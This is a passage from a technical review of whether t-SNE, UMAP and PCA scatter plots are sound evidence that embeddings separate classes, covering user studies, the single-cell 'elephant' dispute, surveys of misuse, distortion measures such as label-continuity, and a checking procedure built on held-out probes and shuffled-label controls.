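| Find the group of a marked point | 86% (UMAP) | 67% | 74% |
| Find the nearest group | 44% (UMAP) | 32% | 60% |
| Find the densest group | 41% (t-SNLE, a linear variant of t-SNE) | 29% | 46% |

People were good at finding groups in UMAP and t-SNE plots. Precision and recall were both 89% with UMAP and 85% with t-SNE, significantly better than with any of the other ten methods.

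Participants judged distance and density poorly with every method. Their average precision in the distance task was 32%, only slightly better than the 28% or so expected from picking one of the other classes at random, given the numbers of classes in the eight data sets. For density, they averaged 29%, compared with about 21% for guessing.

Xia and colleagues had expected PCA to be the best method for judging distances, but its precision was 39.3%, significantly below UMAP's 43.9%. PCA had higher recall, 73.5% compared with 54.4%, but overlap can raise recall. If a map merges several classes into one group, someone who selects the whole group captures the right class along with the wrong ones.

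The test conditions favoured the methods. Xia and colleagues kept only data sets whose classes were visibly separate in at least one map. Twenty other students, who knew the number and sizes of the classes, had chosen the best perplexity or number of neighbours for each data set. Every data set had clusters, so the experiment measured how often readers find existing classes but not how often they see groups in data without any.

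The participants also ranked the twelve maps of each data set by how well they separated the clusters, with 12 points for first place and 1 for last. UMAP averaged 9.26 and t-SNE 8.60, while PCA averaged 5.86 and MDS 5.16. These preferences correlated with precision and recall in the first task (0.73 and 0.76), so people tended to prefer the maps they read more accurately. But they would probably also like maps with gaps that aren't in the data. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that if a method splits one cluster in two, a participant could take both halves for real clusters.

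Figures in machine-learning papers usually colour the points by class, so readers judge how well the classes are separated. Xia and colleagues cite work by Aupetit and Sedlmair, who compared many numerical measures with people's judgements of class separation in coloured scatter plots. The best predictor of those judgements was neighbour purity computed on the map. If readers respond mainly to purity in the map, they can judge the embeddings correctly only if purity in the map resembles purity in the embeddings.

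### The elephant dispute

Biologists have argued for years about how well people's readings of these plots match the data. Single-cell data sets record the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, and researchers commonly map the cells with t-SNE or UMAP and colour them by cell type. A 2019 tutorial, *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, recommended UMAP as best practice for exploring such data, but warned that t-SNE may exaggerate the differences between cell populations.

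Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that these maps distort the data so badly that they are counterproductive even for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the map with those in the gene data, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they share no cells. The average was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. They also ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings in the maps correlated with those in the gene data at 0.4 or less.

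To show how arbitrary t-SNE and UMAP maps are, Chari and Pachter built Picasso, a neural network that arranges cells in any chosen shape, including an elephant, while trying to preserve the distances between them. Judged by correlation, the elephant map preserved the distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and it preserved the spread within each type better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion. They argue that both correlations measure how well the map preserves distances, whereas biologists usually want to know which cells belong together. They computed four other scores on the same three data sets, three of which use the cell-type labels. Neighbour accuracy measures how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the map share its type, and neighbour recall measures how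 many of those ten are also its neighbours in the gene data. The other two are the silhouette score of the cell types in the map and adjusted mutual information, which measures how well clusters found in the map match the types.

| Score | t-SNE and UMAP | Two-dimensional PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances and spreads | Similar to or below the elephant | PCA best |
| Neighbour accuracy | Above 90% | Below 62% |
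| Neighbour recall | Above 15%, but below 40% | Below 5% |
| Silhouette score of the map | Higher by more than 0.3 | |
| Adjusted mutual information | Higher by more than 0.25 | |

The two sides agree that the maps lose most of a cell's individual neighbours. A neighbour recall of 15% to 40% converts to a Jaccard distance of roughly 0.92 to 0.75, which is consistent with the distances above 0.7 that Chari and Pachter found. Lause and colleagues add that the replacements are mostly cells of the same type, so a map can get most of a cell's neighbours wrong and still show its type correctly.

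Neighbour accuracy bears more directly on class separability than the other scores in this exchange, provided that one compares its value in the map with its value in the data. The correlations of distances hardly bear on it, because two cell types can be easy to tell apart whether the map puts them near each other or far apart. The silhouette score of the map is also weak evidence. Lause and colleagues found it much higher in the maps than in the gene data. They suggested that distances in the gene data suffer from having so many dimensions, so preserving them may be undesirable. This is a fair defence of the maps as a guide to cell types, but a sharp rise in the silhouette score from the data to the map is also the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues proved possible.

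The two papers differ on neighbour accuracy. Lause and colleagues found that accuracy in the maps was similar to or higher than in the gene data. Chari and Pachter predicted the labels of 30% of the cells from their 50 nearest neighbours and did consistently worse in two dimensions than in higher-dimensional versions of the data. The papers used mostly different data sets and different numbers of neighbours, so both results can be correct.

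The origin of the labels also matters. Lause and colleagues used cell types that the original researchers had found by clustering the gene data, which favours any method that displays clusters. So they also simulated a data set with known classes. Again, t-SNE and UMAP separated the classes, but PCA and the elephant did not. This is good evidence that t-SNE and UMAP can display real classes, but it does not test whether they also show false separation. In one of Chari and Pachter's data sets, the labels came from an independent source, DNA barcodes that recorded which of 96 drug combinations each cell had received. Prediction was worse in two dimensions there too.

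Another experiment by Chari and Pachter is more troubling for anyone who judges class separation by eye. Lause and colleagues replied only to the elephant argument and do not discuss this experiment. It used data from mouse embryos that had developed inside or outside the uterus, merged by software meant to remove technical differences between the two sets. For each cell, Chari and Pachter computed the share of neighbours from the same condition. In one version of the merged data, the two conditions were well mixed, but the UMAP map made them look more separate. In another version, made with the same workflow but different scaling, some groups of cells were completely unmixed, yet the map showed them as well mixed.

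They also compared two merging methods, MNN and Scanorama, on cells from the pancreas. The methods mixed the cells about equally well in the merged data. In the UMAP maps, however, the MNN cells looked well mixed and the Scanorama cells looked unmixed, so a reader would have preferred MNN because of a difference the map had introduced. Researchers who compare maps of two networks and favour the one with more clearly separated clusters run the same risk.

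Both sides oppose using the two-dimensional coordinates for further calculations and want researchers to check anything they see in a map against the original data. They disagree about whether the map is worth drawing. Chari and Pachter fear that researchers will adjust the settings until the map shows what they expect. They also point out that common software packages use the same neighbour graph to cluster the cells and to draw the map, so agreement between the clusters and the map is not independent confirmation.

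De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and one of UMAP's creators, defend the maps. They compare them to microscopes and telescopes and cite examples from their own work, such as a map of scientific abstracts that revealed clusters of retracted papers. They also note that clustering algorithms attract less criticism even though they arguably distort the data more, by forcing every point into a discrete group. These are good reasons to use maps to look for hypotheses, but they don't justify using a map to decide whether a hypothesis is true.

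### How researchers choose their maps

Readers see only the map that a researcher chose to publish, and the choice is often careless. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the field that builds interactive tools for exploring data, for the latest version of their paper, from July 2026. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. In 44% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of method. When they did give one, they often claimed that t-SNE or UMAP represented the data faithfully, even when the task depended on distances that neither method preserves. Some cited the original UMAP paper as proof that UMAP preserves large-scale structure. The pattern remained when Jeon and colleagues left out papers published before the well-known guides to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019).

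They judged misuse by their own view of which tasks suit which method, and some of those views are debatable. For example, they list finding outliers as a suitable task for t-SNE, although Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map cannot show an extreme outlier as extreme. Their finding that so many papers give no reason is more reliable, since it depends only on what the papers contain.

They also interviewed 12 practitioners, six from visual analytics and six from other areas. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticize a less familiar method, and two had asked ChatGPT which method to use.

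Eight of the 12 respondents said they had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated classes or clusters. If a researcher tries many settings and publishes the map with the widest gaps, the gaps are partly a result of the selection. A reader cannot correct for this without knowing how many maps the researcher rejected.

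All eight experts Jeon and colleagues interviewed agreed that misuse continues despite published warnings. Five blamed the quality of t-SNE and UMAP software, which makes other methods inconvenient by comparison. Two suggested that people innately prefer well-separated clusters. The experts had published on the misuse of such methods, so their agreement that a problem exists is not surprising.

Jeon and colleagues propose automating part of the choice. Software would handle the repetitive work of configuring a method and warn users about doubtful settings, possibly with the help of a language model with access to reliable information about the methods. Users would still make the final decision. The researchers worry that full automation would leave people unable to recognise a bad map, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows the best balance. Better defaults would prevent some errors, but software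 that optimises a map for visible separation would automate the practice that the eight interviewees described.

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted 21,249 papers outside computer science that cite dimensionality reduction methods. They read 71 of them closely, from biology, chemistry, physics and business. PCA was by far the most common method in the 71. The most common way of interpreting a map was to compare several clusters, which 46 of the papers (65%) did.

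In the most common workflow, researchers knew the classes in advance, drew a map, and took visible separation as proof that their measurements could distinguish the classes. For example, one group analysed 41 honey samples with an "electronic tongue", a set of electrical measurements, and mapped the results with PCA. They took the separate groups in the map as confirmation that the device could identify the flower each honey came from. Cashman and colleagues describe this use of a map as an ad-hoc statistical test. A machine-learning paper that presents islands in a t-SNE map as evidence of a good network does the same thing.

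### Does PCA show class separability better?

Jeon and colleagues conclude that PCA and MDS suit the study of class separability better than t-SNE and UMAP. They define the task as judging both how much the classes mix and how far apart they lie. Their conclusion is reasonable for distance, since t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate the distances between classes. But in the 2026 version of their paper, they acknowledge that t-SNE and UMAP can show the degree of mixing well, which they did not say in an earlier version. Mixing matters far more than distance to whether a rule can tell the classes apart on new inputs, so their conclusion does not follow for that question.

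The user study by Xia and colleagues is weaker evidence than Jeon and colleagues suggest when they cite it as showing that people judge the distances between clusters more accurately with methods such as PCA. The study found higher recall for PCA but higher precision for UMAP, and Xia and colleagues rejected their hypothesis that PCA would do best.

PCA can also merge classes that are easy to separate, as it did for the simulated cells of Lause and colleagues. A calculation shows how severe this can be. Suppose an image classifier has 512-dimensional embeddings and ten classes whose means are all equally far apart, as in neural collapse. Suppose also that the points spread equally in all directions around their class means, and that their average squared distance from their own class mean equals the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. Any two class means are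 then about 34 standard deviations apart, and a linear rule would make practically no errors.

The ten class means vary equally across nine dimensions, so two PCA axes can capture only two ninths of the variation between classes. If the axes fall at random within those nine dimensions, the two means that land closest together are typically a little over two standard deviations apart in the map, about a fifteenth of their true distance. About one in eight points from each of those two classes would then lie closer to the other class's mean. The problem gets worse with more classes.

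Cashman and colleagues give a real example from chemistry. Researchers measured turmeric plants of three species by nuclear magnetic resonance, and PCA could not clearly distinguish the species. PLS-DA, a supervised method that looks for directions that separate known classes, did assign the samples to three groups. This fits the pattern, but the study had only 42 samples, and the result would be convincing only if the PLS-DA model had also worked on new plants.

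Cashman and colleagues criticise researchers for the opposite choice. They object to the wide use of PCA for finding clusters, a task they consider it unsuitable for. Jeon co-wrote both this paper and the other one, and the papers' advice is consistent only if finding clusters is treated as a separate task from measuring the distance between known classes. A researcher who colours a map by class to see whether the colours form separate groups is doing a little of both.

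A gap between two classes in a PCA map is real, but an overlap is weak evidence that the classes are inseparable. t-SNE shows more of the separation that exists, but it can also show gaps that are not in the data, so readers have to check any particular gap by other means.

### Maps that carried a public claim

Misreading a map can do serious harm when the classes are groups of people. The All of Us project, which aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States, published a UMAP map of its participants' genetic data in which racial and ethnic groups seemed to form distinct clusters. The map drew heavy criticism. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) repeated the analysis on public HapMap3 data from African Americans, Puerto Ricans, and people from Britain, Spain and the Yoruba population of Nigeria.

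UMAP placed the African Americans and Puerto Ricans in two distinct clusters, with some members of each group in the other's cluster. In the PCA map, the first axis separated the European from the West African populations, and the two American groups were spread out between them without a clear division. Irizarry concludes that UMAP exaggerated the separation. Overlap in a PCA map would not prove this by itself, but the map matches the known history of mixed ancestry in both groups, and Irizarry also found that UMAP broke up 100 random points from a single Gaussian. He still considers UMAP useful for exploration and grants that linear methods can hardly match its separation of the handwritten digits in MNIST.

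*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) uses the same map as an example of what goes wrong when readers aren't shown the uncertainty. The paper proposes combining many runs to reveal unstable structure. It also reports that maps of some data sets are extremely stable even though they are fitting noise.

Some recent research on language models checks plots with measurements. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their number helix by intervening on the model, and Gupta and colleagues tested the ring of weekdays the same way. The weekday tests showed that the obvious reading of the plot needed correcting.

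In other work, separation in the map is a design goal. *InfoCIR* (2026) presents an image search system that lets users browse results on a UMAP map. The designers chose UMAP partly because it tends to produce compact clusters with "clearer inter-class separation". Before drawing the map, the system also filters the image embeddings to remove differences of style and make the classes easier to separate. This probably helps users find images, but the gaps in the map come partly from the filters and partly from UMAP, so they are poor evidence of how well the original embeddings separate the classes.

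## What should be measured before a plot is used as evidence?

Class separability is a property of the embeddings, so a researcher can mostly assess it before plotting anything. The procedure below starts with classifiers run on the embeddings and adds controls that show where their accuracy comes from. The next step is to make the t-SNE map and measure how far it departs from the embeddings.

### Classifiers on held-out inputs

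The researcher first sets aside inputs that were not used to train the network, because a network can cluster its training inputs by label even when the labels are random. The researcher then fits the classifiers on some of these inputs and scores them on the rest. Related inputs, such as several photographs of one person, should all be in the same group. Otherwise a nearest-neighbour classifier can succeed by finding another photograph of the same person.

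The embeddings should be tested with two classifiers, a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Nearest-neighbour accuracy depends on the same distances that t-SNE uses, so it indicates how much class structure is available to t-SNE. If the probe reaches 97% on two classes of equal size and the nearest-neighbour classifier only 55%, a mixed map is expected and isn't evidence that the network failed to separate the classes. Anyone who reduces the embeddings with PCA before t-SNE should run both classifiers before and after the reduction, since PCA can discard the direction that separates the classes.

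Accuracies also need margins of error. At 90% accuracy on 500 test inputs, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a two-point gap between networks tested on separate samples of that size could easily be due to chance. Recall for each class and counts of which classes the probe confuses are worth reporting, because plots can lead readers to make claims about particular pairs of classes.

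### Shuffled labels, an untrained network and raw inputs

Shuffling the labels among the held-out inputs, refitting the probe and scoring it on the test part shows what accuracy to expect when the labels are unrelated to the embeddings. This accuracy should average 50% with two equal classes, and it can be 90% when one class makes up 90% of the inputs.

A shuffled-label control must repeat every choice the researcher made. Suppose someone probes 28 layers of a network, scores each on the same 100 test inputs and reports the best score. With random binary labels, each score would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 28 independent scores would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so picking the best layer inflates the result by less than this. Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels measures the inflation.

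An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights shows how much separation exists without learning. In the maps by Rauber and colleagues, random weights already kept most of the MNIST digits apart. A probe on the raw inputs, such as pixels or word counts, shows how separable the classes were before the network processed them. This control showed Bhattacharya and colleagues that BERT's 58% on ambiguous sentences was worse than simple word statistics. If the trained network does no better than these two baselines, the classes may well be separable, but not because of what the network learned.

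### The neighbour graph

Before running t-SNE, a researcher can also check whether its affinities link members of the same class. Van der Hoorn and colleagues designed their precision and recall measures for this purpose. A layout can't be expected to show class structure that is missing from the neighbour graph these affinities form, but if the graph has that structure and the map doesn't show it, the layout step lost it.

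They demonstrated the second case on the nerve-fibre data. In one UMAP map, another class appeared to split one of the eight classes in two. But the recall of the divided class was very high, meaning that chains of same-class neighbours connected nearly all its members, and a second run with the same settings showed it in one piece. Some of its points had lower precision, which showed that the two classes really were neighbours. The second map had a better silhouette score, but the score could not show whether the split in the first was an artifact.

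The first case occurred in 735 recordings of human activity, each with 561 measurements and one of six labels. In the 15-neighbour graph, one activity had 97% of its link weight within its own class. Two others were mixed together, as were the remaining three. The map showed the same three groups. A linear probe might still tell all six activities apart, since the graph contains only links between neighbours.

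Precision and recall can also guide the choice of perplexity. Van der Hoorn and colleagues combined them into one score and searched for the perplexity that maximised it. For the fibre data, which has eight classes, this was 606, far above the default of 30, with a score of 0.95 out of 1. One class was still in pieces at 606. It became connected only at 1,331, where several other classes were no longer well separated from one another in the map.

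But the score uses the class labels, so searching for its maximum favours maps that agree with those labels. This is useful for displaying known classes but a problem if the map is meant to be evidence that the classes separate. van der Hoorn and colleagues advise against tuning the graph to match groups from a clustering algorithm, because that could impose structure the data lack. Choosing the perplexity on one half of the held-out points and plotting the other half would reduce the problem. The method also involves other free choices, such as how densely connected a class must be to count as whole. It agreed better with existing label-based measures for t-SNE than for UMAP.

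### Drawing the map

The map should show held-out points coloured by their true labels. The researcher should choose the layer, the number of points, any PCA reduction, the starting layout and the perplexities before seeing a map. For a few thousand points, a reasonable plan is to show perplexities of 10, 30 and 100, each with three seeds. If t-SNE starts from a PCA layout, the seed hardly matters, so three separate samples of held-out points are a better test than three seeds.

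### Trustworthiness and continuity

Trustworthiness and continuity compare each point's neighbours in the map with its neighbours in the embeddings, without using labels. Trustworthiness falls when the map places strangers next to a point. Continuity falls when the map moves true neighbours away. By the definition in *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023), the trustworthiness $T$ of a map of $n$ points, judged by $k$ neighbours each, is 1 minus a total penalty $S$ divided by its largest possible value:

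$$T = 1 - \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S = \sum_i \sum_{j \in F_i} (R_{ij} - k), \qquad S_{\max} = \tfrac12\, n k\,(2n - 3k - 1).$$

Here $F_i$ is the set of point $i$'s false neighbours, the points that are among its $k$ nearest in the map but not in the embeddings. $R_{ij}$ is the rank of point $j$ among the neighbours of point $i$ in the embeddings, with the nearest ranked 1. A false neighbour therefore lowers the score more the farther it is from point $i$ in the embeddings. Continuity uses the same formula with the map and the embeddings swapped. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible map to 1 for a perfect one.

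Trustworthiness scores are higher than many readers would expect. For 1,000 points and $k = 10$, a map that arranges the points at random scores about 0.5, not 0. If one of each point's ten map neighbours is false and ranks 500th in the original space, the score is still 0.95. If all ten of every point's map neighbours are false but rank 11th to 20th in the original space, the score is 0.994.

An average over all points can also miss a serious local error. Suppose a map cuts a circle of 1,000 evenly spaced points open into a line. Only the ten points nearest the cut lose any neighbours, so continuity is about 0.997. A reader worried about false separation needs continuity at least as much as trustworthiness, because a false gap separates true neighbours, although *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* ranks continuity as less important.

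Neither score can detect the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues proved possible. Both depend only on the order of each point's neighbours, which is the same in the PBMC3k cells and their impostor dataset, so a given map gets the same scores whichever dataset it is compared with.

### Label-trustworthiness and label-continuity

The silhouette score of a map has a different flaw, which is that it rewards separation whether or not the embeddings have it. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Classes are not Clusters*, proposed two measures that compare the separation of classes in both spaces:

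1. For every pair of classes, score how well the two classes form separate clusters in the embeddings, from 0 to 1, and do the same in the map.
2. Subtract the map's score from the embeddings' score. A positive difference means that the map has pushed the two classes together, and a negative one means that it has pulled them apart.
3. Average the positive differences over all pairs, counting the negative ones as 0, and subtract the average from 1. This gives label-trustworthiness. The same calculation with the sizes of the negative differences gives label-continuity.

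Low label-continuity is the warning sign of false separation, and low label-trustworthiness is the warning sign of hidden separation. The scores in this example are invented:

| Class pair | Score in the embeddings | Score in the map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Cats and trucks | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Dogs and trucks | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |

Label-continuity is $1 - (0.7 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.73$, and label-trustworthiness is $1 - 0.1/3 = 0.97$. The map makes the classes look more separate than they are, and the table shows that cats and dogs account for most of the error. The table of pairs is more useful than the two averages, because averaging can hide such a pair. With ten classes there are 45 pairs, and if cats and dogs were the only distorted pair, label-continuity would be 0.98.

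Jeon and colleagues rejected the silhouette score for step 1 because adding a constant to all distances changes it, and distances in high-dimensional data contain a large shared constant. They used two other measures instead. The first, distance consistency, depends on how many points lie closer to the other class's mean than to their own class's mean. Rescaled, it is 1 if no points do and 0 if half of them do. For cats and dogs, the 0.2 in the embeddings would mean that 40% of the points are closer to the wrong mean, and the 0.9 in the map would mean that 5% are. The second measure is a variant of the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the spread within classes with the distances between their means.

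They tested the measures in six experiments with known distortions. In one, they kept a map of six well-separated discs fixed while gradually moving the six corresponding balls in 100 dimensions on top of one another. The map's silhouette score stayed constant because the map did not change. Trustworthiness and continuity both fell, which revealed an error but not whether the map overstated or understated the separation. Label-continuity fell and label-trustworthiness did not, as intended. However, label-continuity fell only just before the balls coincided when it was computed with distance consistency, and earlier when it was computed with the Calinski-Harabasz index.

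The two versions also give different results for t-SNE. Jeon and colleagues mapped 94 labelled data sets at perplexities from 1 to 1,024. With the Calinski-Harabasz version, t-SNE exaggerated class separation at intermediate perplexities and understated it at very low and very high ones. With distance consistency, label-continuity dropped only slightly. Jeon and colleagues conclude that t-SNE distorts the distance between separate classes but represents strong overlap well. In Fashion-MNIST, for example, pullovers, coats and shirts overlapped in the original pixels and in every map from perplexity 4 to 1,024.

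These measures test whether points cluster around their class means, and classes can be separable without doing so. Two concentric rings share a mean, so distance consistency is close to 0 even though a simple rule separates them. For the two classes in 2,000 dimensions with centres 10 apart, distance consistency in the embeddings is almost 1, so a map with a clean gap would count as faithful by that measure. Judged by the silhouette score of 0.012, the same gap would be a gross exaggeration. Distance consistency is the better guide to whether a classifier would work, while the silhouette score better indicates whether the gap is as wide as it looks.

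Distance consistency can also be too high when the embeddings have many dimensions and the classes have few points, because each point pulls its own class mean towards itself. Suppose 400 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 2,000 dimensions are split at random into two equal classes. By the Gaussian formulas, only about 1.3% of the points lie closer to the wrong mean, which gives a score of 0.97 for meaningless labels. A map would correctly show the labels as mixed, but label-trustworthiness would then indicate that t-SNE had hidden a separation. Computing the class means from one half of the points and scoring the other half avoids this bias, and a run with shuffled labels reveals it.

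*Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 133 papers on the reliability of such maps, stresses that the measure must fit the task and recommends cluster-level measures for studying clusters. The gap index, proposed in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026), focuses on the empty areas of a map and on whether visible features are real. This suits a reader interpreting class islands better than an average over neighbourhoods does.

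### Many runs and slightly different data

All of these measures assess one map of one data set. Running the method many times is the simplest way to find out whether a pattern is fragile. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* did this for UMAP with default settings on 31 data sets, up to 1,000 times each. The researchers aligned the maps by shifting, rotating and scaling them, then placed each point at its median position. The maps varied much more for some data sets than for others. For a three-dimensional data set of circles, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, but the median map recovered the clusters in the original data.

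Repeating a run does not expose an error that the method makes every time. In UMAP maps of a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the median of 1,000 runs looked almost the same as a single run, but both showed dense and sparse patches that the distribution does not contain. The proposed remedy is to alter the data before each run. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the spurious patches without much effect on the quality measures. Larger changes damaged local neighbourhoods but improved several large-scale measures.

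Median maps scored about as well as single runs on most measures, but not on neighbour purity, the measure closest to class separation. The paper also presents five ways to draw the variation, including ellipses around each point and lines that trace its movement, but does not test whether any of them helps readers. Its experiments used only UMAP.

In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) test three ways in which data might have come out differently by resampling the points, duplicating some of the most unusual ones, or adding noise. They increase the strength of each change step by step, each time drawing a new map and computing measures such as trustworthiness and continuity. They also mark the points whose scores vary most.

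They found that a plot can score well on the original data and still be unstable. Across five data sets, t-SNE generally had higher trustworthiness and continuity than UMAP. Yet when they duplicated a few unusual cells in PBMC3k, a blood-cell data set, one cell type spread out and mixed with another that had looked more distinct. Adding a little noise to data on developing worm cells merged separate paths in the t-SNE map. PCA was also fragile. When they added 1% duplicated outliers, only one of several paths of neuron development was still clearly visible.

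The results also show that measures can disagree with one another and with how clear a map looks. UMAP maps of resampled data moved far more than t-SNE maps did, although both had similar average trustworthiness. Multidimensional scaling scored better than PCA on most of the chosen measures for the worm cells, but the neuron paths were easier to see in the PCA map. Hasan and colleagues set no threshold for an acceptable change, because that depends on the task. The measures they emphasise track neighbourhoods rather than class separation, so nearest-neighbour accuracy in the map is a sensible addition for judging separation. The computing time is moderate, at about 43 minutes on a laptop for each of two kinds of change to 6,188 worm cells.

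### Tools that flag individual points

*Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) introduced one of the first tools for flagging particular points in single-cell plots. For each cell, scDEED ranks the nearest half of all cells by distance in the gene data and computes a reliability score, a correlation that measures how well their distances in the plot follow the same order. It then shuffles each gene's values among the cells, plots the scrambled data and computes the scores again. scDEED calls a cell "dubious" if its original score is at or below the 5th percentile of the scrambled scores, and "trustworthy" if it is at or above the 95th.

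scDEED then picks the settings that produce the fewest dubious cells. For 24,985 cells from the freshwater animal Hydra, it raised the t-SNE perplexity from the original study's 40 to 230, and the share of dubious cells fell from 4.77% to 0.51%. For 62,167 immune cells, it raised perplexity from 30 to 750.

A flag from scDEED can indicate either false separation or hidden separation. At perplexity 40, the Hydra map falsely split one type of neuron into two distant groups whose gene activity was hardly distinguishable. It also drew the male germline cells as a continuum, hiding the two clusters in their gene activity. The user has to check the original data to tell which error occurred.

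The tuned map can also hide fine distinctions. scDEED compares each cell with half of the data, so it favours maps with a good medium-scale layout and gives little weight to small differences between close neighbours. At the higher perplexity, five neuron subtypes merged into one group. Xia and colleagues consider this reasonable because average purity fell only from 0.768 for the separate subtypes to 0.744 for the merged group. But the tuned map gives less evidence that a classifier could tell the five subtypes apart.

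*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents the *distortions* package, which draws an ellipse at each point to show how strongly the map stretches distances in each direction, and links points to true neighbours that the map has placed far away. On a sample of 2,000 Hydra cells, the map at perplexity 80 split neighbourhoods that spanned adjacent cell types, which suggests that the gaps were exaggerated. At perplexity 500 these transitions were gradual, but neighbours near the edge of the map ended up on opposite sides. A perplexity of 500 is a quarter of this sample, so the result does not directly test scDEED's choice of 230 for the full Hydra data, but it shows why counting flagged cells can favour one kind of error over another.

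The package's ellipses can restore information that UMAP discards. When one Gaussian group was ten times as spread out as another, UMAP drew them at similar sizes, but the ellipses differed clearly. The flags for broken neighbourhoods are less objective, because the user decides what share of a point's neighbours must be misplaced before the point is flagged. The examples use 10%, 20% and 40% for different data sets, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no specific rule for choosing the threshold. On a torn Swiss roll, the leave-one-out scores of Liu and colleagues also marked the tear, but they did not show where the true neighbours had gone.

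### Choosing among many maps

These tools make it easier to compare many maps, which can tempt researchers to publish the best-looking one. Suppose a researcher compares two copies of the same network, and the silhouette score of a t-SNE map varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the researcher tries 20 settings for one copy and keeps the highest-scoring map, they can expect its score to be about 0.09 above average. If the other copy gets a single map with default settings, the first will look better by about 0.09, although the networks are identical.

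Some researchers openly choose settings that separate the clusters. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025), which maps prompts from safety tests of language models, tried t-SNE perplexities of 30 and 50 and chose between them partly by silhouette score. This can do little harm with two values but could do a great deal with hundreds of settings. In *AVA* (2023), a software agent uses a language model to look at a map and propose new settings. The agent found UMAP settings that separated several classes the default settings had linked. The map alone cannot show whether those classes are also linked in the embeddings, so such an agent also needs a measure like label-continuity.

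*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* warns that relying on single maps encourages confirmation bias and the statistical problem of multiple comparisons, though it does not measure either effect. As with probes, researchers can guard against these problems by choosing settings on one set of held-out inputs, drawing the published map from another, giving every network the same number of attempts, and stating how many maps they made. Choosing settings with a criterion that ignores the labels, such as trustworthiness, is also less likely to favor class separation directly.

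### Reading the map and the probe together

The table applies only if the map shows held-out points and the probe performs at chance when the labels are shuffled. If the probe does not perform at chance, the procedure has a fault that the researcher must fix before using the table.

| Map | Linear probe on held-out inputs | Meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each class forms its own group | Well above the untrained network and the raw inputs | The classes are separable, and training improved this. The width of the gaps may still be exaggerated. | Label-continuity for each pair of classes |
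| Each class forms its own group | High, but no better than the untrained network or the raw inputs | The classes are separable, but they already were in the inputs. | A harder distinction between classes |
| Each class forms its own group | Near chance | Either a flat boundary cannot divide the groups, as with concentric rings, or the plotted points or labels were selected in a way that favours separation. | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, and how the points and labels were chosen |
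| Classes overlap | Well above chance | Hidden separation: the embeddings distinguish the classes, but the map does not show it. | Nearest-neighbour accuracy before and after PCA |
| Classes overlap | Near chance | There is no evidence that the classes are separable, but a curved boundary might still divide them. | A classifier with a hidden layer, and more inputs to train it |
| Groups change with the seed, perplexity or sample | High or low | The map adds nothing reliable, and the probe result stands on its own. | Maps of slightly altered data, to find which groups persist |
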